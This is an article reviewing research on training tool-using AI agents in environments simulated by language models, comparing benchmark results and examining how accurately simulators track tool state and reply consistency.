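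| Fine-tuning only | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Plus practice in the real environment | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| Plus practice in the simulated environment | 64.7 | 34.5 |

Most of the scores published for these tests correspond to a whole number of successes out of 51 or 55, which suggests that the tests had that many tasks. If so, the simulated environment's lead is about two tasks on one test and three on the other, and chance could easily account for it.

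Even if the lead is real, it is poor evidence that false observations are harmless. Li and colleagues attribute the lead to more helpful error messages. When an agent made a scheduling mistake, the real software returned a fixed failure message, while the simulator returned one that identified a conflict with a lunch break. Li and colleagues stress that simulators can work without the environment's data, but the prompt for this one included the task's data, so the more helpful message may have been true.

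### An 8B model as the whole environment

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-8B for every role except the agent. Qwen3-8B generates a task from a list of tool descriptions, simulates the user, writes the tool results and scores the attempt. Before writing a tool result, it checks that the tool exists and that the arguments are present and of the right type, and returns an error if any check fails. Its prompt for this step includes the user's ultimate goal, which the agent may have to discover by asking. The tasks become harder as the agent improves.

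Tang and colleagues argue that the simulator only has to be reasonable and consistent. Suppose a simulated weather tool reports light rain and 52 °F in Seattle. They say the report's accuracy matters less than whether the agent learns to choose the weather tool, pass the right city and date, read the reply and give an answer that agrees with it.

Their results partly support this. The table gives percentage scores for Qwen3-8B-Base and for Qwen3-8B, the version trained as an assistant.

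| Benchmark | Base, before | Base, after | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single turn (Non-Live) | 8.4 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| BFCL, single turn (Live) | 4.7 | 72.5 | 80.3 | 82.2 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 0.0 | 7.9 | 39.9 | 46.4 |
| τ²-Bench, airline | 26.0 | 32.0 | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 4.4 | 5.3 | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 1.8 | 6.1 | 15.8 | 17.5 |

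The base model improved greatly on single-turn tests, which mainly require choosing a tool and writing a valid call, but it remained poor at multi-turn tasks, where later calls depend on earlier results. The ordinary model solved about 52 more of the 800 multi-turn tasks. That gain is larger than chance variation in the tasks would explain, but it comes from a single training run. The same model's three gains on τ²-Bench were one, three and two tasks.

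Simulated replies also compared well with replies from working code. EnvScaler, an earlier method, trains agents in environments that a language model has written as executable programs. On multi-turn BFCL, the ordinary Qwen3-8B scored 44.5% after training with EnvScaler, slightly less than after training in the simulated environment. Qwen3-4B scored higher with EnvScaler, 38.8% against 35.6%, but took more than four times as long to train. The two methods use different tasks and rewards, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using replies from working code.

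The gains were smaller when calls could change the tools' state. After training on simulated versions of EnvScaler's tools, the base model scored only 1.0% on multi-turn BFCL. Tang and colleagues note that this set of tools was also much smaller, which could explain part of the difference. A stronger model rated the simulated EnvScaler tools 4.82 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.77 for the ordinary simulated tools. Either the quality of the replies wasn't the problem, or the stronger model missed errors that mattered for training.

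Skills learned in one simulated setting may not transfer to another. Tang and colleagues also tested a Qwen3-8B agent that Simia's developers trained on airline and retail tasks and released. It scored 38.0% on airline tasks, compared with the original model's 24.0%, but only 2.0% on multi-turn BFCL, where the original scored 39.9%. Narrow training could cause a similar drop with real tools, so simulation isn't necessarily the cause.

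### Simulated search with real answers

*ZeroSearch* appears to provide stronger evidence for the weather argument. It replaces Google with a fine-tuned language model during reinforcement learning, then tests the agent with real Google searches. Agents trained with a 7B simulator did about as well as those trained with real search, and agents trained with a 14B simulator did better. Tang and colleagues cite this result to support their view.

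But the simulator's prompt contains the question and its correct answer, so when told to write "useful" documents, the simulator can include the fact the agent needs, even if it makes up the surrounding text. The reward also depends on how many words the agent's answer shares with the correct one. An agent that relies on a false document therefore loses reward, whereas an agent in the fully simulated weather example can earn reward by repeating a false temperature. The search experiment shows that a model can replace a search engine when it is given the correct answer, but this doesn't establish that the answers are unimportant.

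The simulator also writes deliberately unhelpful documents, more often as training goes on. At step i of m, the probability of these "noisy" documents is

pᵢ = pₛ + (pₑ − pₛ) × (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3,

where pₛ and pₑ are the starting and final probabilities. Halfway through training, the probability has made only a third of its total rise, because (4^0.5 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The agent first learns how to search and later has to cope with poor results, while the reward continues to favour true answers.

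A better test would use a world whose facts are false but consistent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that agents trained in fully invented, self-consistent worlds transferred their skills to real search tasks. This result is the best support so far for the weather argument, at least for search, where the agent gathers information without changing anything. An agent is also less likely to mistake invented facts for real ones when the world is obviously fictional.

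### When the same call gives different answers

Consistency is harder to achieve in reinforcement learning than in a single conversation, because the agent attempts each task many times. Suppose it tries 16 times to cancel an order, and each time it checks whether the order has shipped. A simulator with no record of the earlier attempts might return "shipped" in eight attempts and "not shipped" in the other eight. The agent can complete the task only when the order hasn't shipped, so training would reinforce everything it did in the eight lucky attempts and discourage the same decisions in the rest.

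Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, address this with a list of past calls and answers for each task:

M = {(u₁, y₁), (u₂, y₂), …},

where u is a tool call with its arguments and y is the reply. When the agent makes a new call, the simulator looks for one in the list that means the same thing, even if the wording differs, and gives a consistent reply. If it finds none, it writes a new reply and adds the pair to the list. With 16 attempts of ten calls each, the list can't exceed 160 entries, and in practice it averaged about 30. That is short enough to fit in the simulator's prompt, so the system needs no separate search.

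After training, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 15.0% to 34.5% on airline tasks, from 8.8% to 38.2% on telecom and from 32.5% to 57.2% on retail. Lyu and colleagues credit the list with making training more stable, but their ablation on these benchmarks removed other parts of the method, so it doesn't measure how much the list contributed.

The ablation did show that the simulated environment helped when the agent had to obtain hidden information from it. In the full method, a request might say only that a checkout service is failing, while the simulated user knows that a new version has just gone live. When the instructions contained every detail, the agent scored 22.0%, 28.9% and 35.3% on the same three domains, about the same as when it trained on mathematics and search problems without any simulated tool tasks.

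Stored answers are wrong when a repeated call should return something different. If an agent reads a file, edits it and reads it again, the second reading should show the edit, but a list that matches calls only by tool and arguments would return the old contents. The simulator would have to detect that the edit had made the stored answer out of date.

Other systems mix real and simulated results. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) replay a recorded tool result when they have one and use a language model to simulate the rest. Their agent scored 8 to 12 points higher on three benchmarks than one trained only by supervised fine-tuning. They found that rewarding individual steps amplified the noise from the simulated tools and from the model that judged the attempts, so they assigned rewards more coarsely. *ParaAgent* (2026) checks each call against fixed rules, generates replies with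 a model trained on 241,949 real requests and responses, and saves the replies for reuse.

### Measuring the simulator against real code

A consistent simulator can still be wrong about what an action did. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui et al., 2026) tested this with 400 tool calls in 167 environments written as code. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the state before the call, the call and the tool's source code, and had to predict the reply and list every change to the stored state. Running the code supplied the correct answers, so the scoring didn't depend on a model's judgement.

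Liu and colleagues then repeated the test with 100 calls for each number of changes. The table shows how often the models predicted the final state exactly, from the worst model to the best.

| State changes caused by the call | Original test (%) | Larger test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100 | 98–100 |
| 1 | 36–72 | 53–81 |
| 2 | 8–28 | 22–39 |
| 3 | 24–36 | 0–30 |
| 4 | 6–30 | 11–19 |
| 5 | 0–4 | 1–6 |
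| 6 | 0–8 | 3–9 |
| 7 | 6–50 | 6–24 |
| 8 to 12 | 0–25 | 0–10 |

The models almost always recognised when a call changed nothing, but their accuracy fell steeply when a call made several changes at once. If a model got each change right 70% of the time and the errors were independent, it would get all five changes right 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The best model in the larger test did so 6% of the time. Accuracy partly recovered at seven changes, mostly because of repetitive updates, such as blocking a run of dates in a calendar, where one rule produces every change.

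One call in the test verifies a one-time password. It has to mark the user as verified, record the time, update the number of attempts, mark the password as used and update the session. Six of the seven models wrote exactly the right reply, but none got all five changes right. The time came from the computer's clock, so no model could have predicted it exactly. But unpredictable values like this appear in only 23–28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes, so the models made ordinary mistakes in most of the others.

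For four of the models, between 50% and 64% of the failures on these calls came with a perfect reply. An agent would see nothing wrong unless it later checked the session and found that the user still wasn't verified. A judge that reads only the replies could miss such an error, which may be why the stateful tools in Tang and colleagues' study received such high ratings.

Simulating a tool is harder in real training than in the test, because the simulator usually has to infer the current state from the conversation without access to the tool's code. Its errors can also compound from one call to the next. But the test is too strict in one way, since a small mismatch in a field the agent never looks at would do no harm.

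Enabling reasoning raised the best overall accuracy only slightly, from 42.3% to 43.5%. A 4-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained for the purpose reached 45.3%, but was right on only 2% of the calls with five changes. These scores affect how to interpret two earlier results. Lyu and colleagues found that a larger simulator didn't produce better agents, and Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a 397B one. Those results might mean that accuracy doesn't matter much, but they might also mean that the larger simulators weren't much more accurate about state.

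### Which lessons need true replies

The evidence is strongest for learning to format tool calls and choose the right tool. A simulator can check both against the tool descriptions without knowing facts about the world. The base model's gains on single-turn BFCL show that agents can learn these skills from an 8B simulator. Agents can probably also learn to read replies when the replies are false, provided that the replies are consistent with each other and the reward doesn't depend on outside facts. This is partly inference, because the experiments trained several skills at once, but it is supported by the fact that training in invented worlds transferred to real search.

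Debugging requires an accurate account of what went wrong. In one *EnvSimBench* example, a call adds three valid wildlife sightings to a database. Three models rejected the sightings because they judged valid latitudes, such as 38.75, to be invalid. A fourth called them duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. An agent trained on these replies would learn to fix a correct call. No study has measured how much damage this does, but there is indirect evidence from AgentMath, whose scores rose by 3.5 points on both mathematics tests when real code outputs replaced predicted ones.

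Learning what actions cause should be even more sensitive to the simulator's errors, because the agent is learning how those actions change the state. An agent that also learns to predict its observations would copy the errors directly. The weak results with stateful tools also suggest this sensitivity, though the smaller set of tools could explain them too. A direct test would train two agents on the same tasks with the same rewards, one receiving real replies and the other replies with errors in the state.

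Tang and colleagues suggest using simulation for the first stage of training, or for tools that are too expensive to run. Because simulated environments hallucinate and handle persistent state badly, *ToolVerse* (2026) instead automatically turns tool descriptions into working programs. A language model helps build the environment, but code produces the replies.
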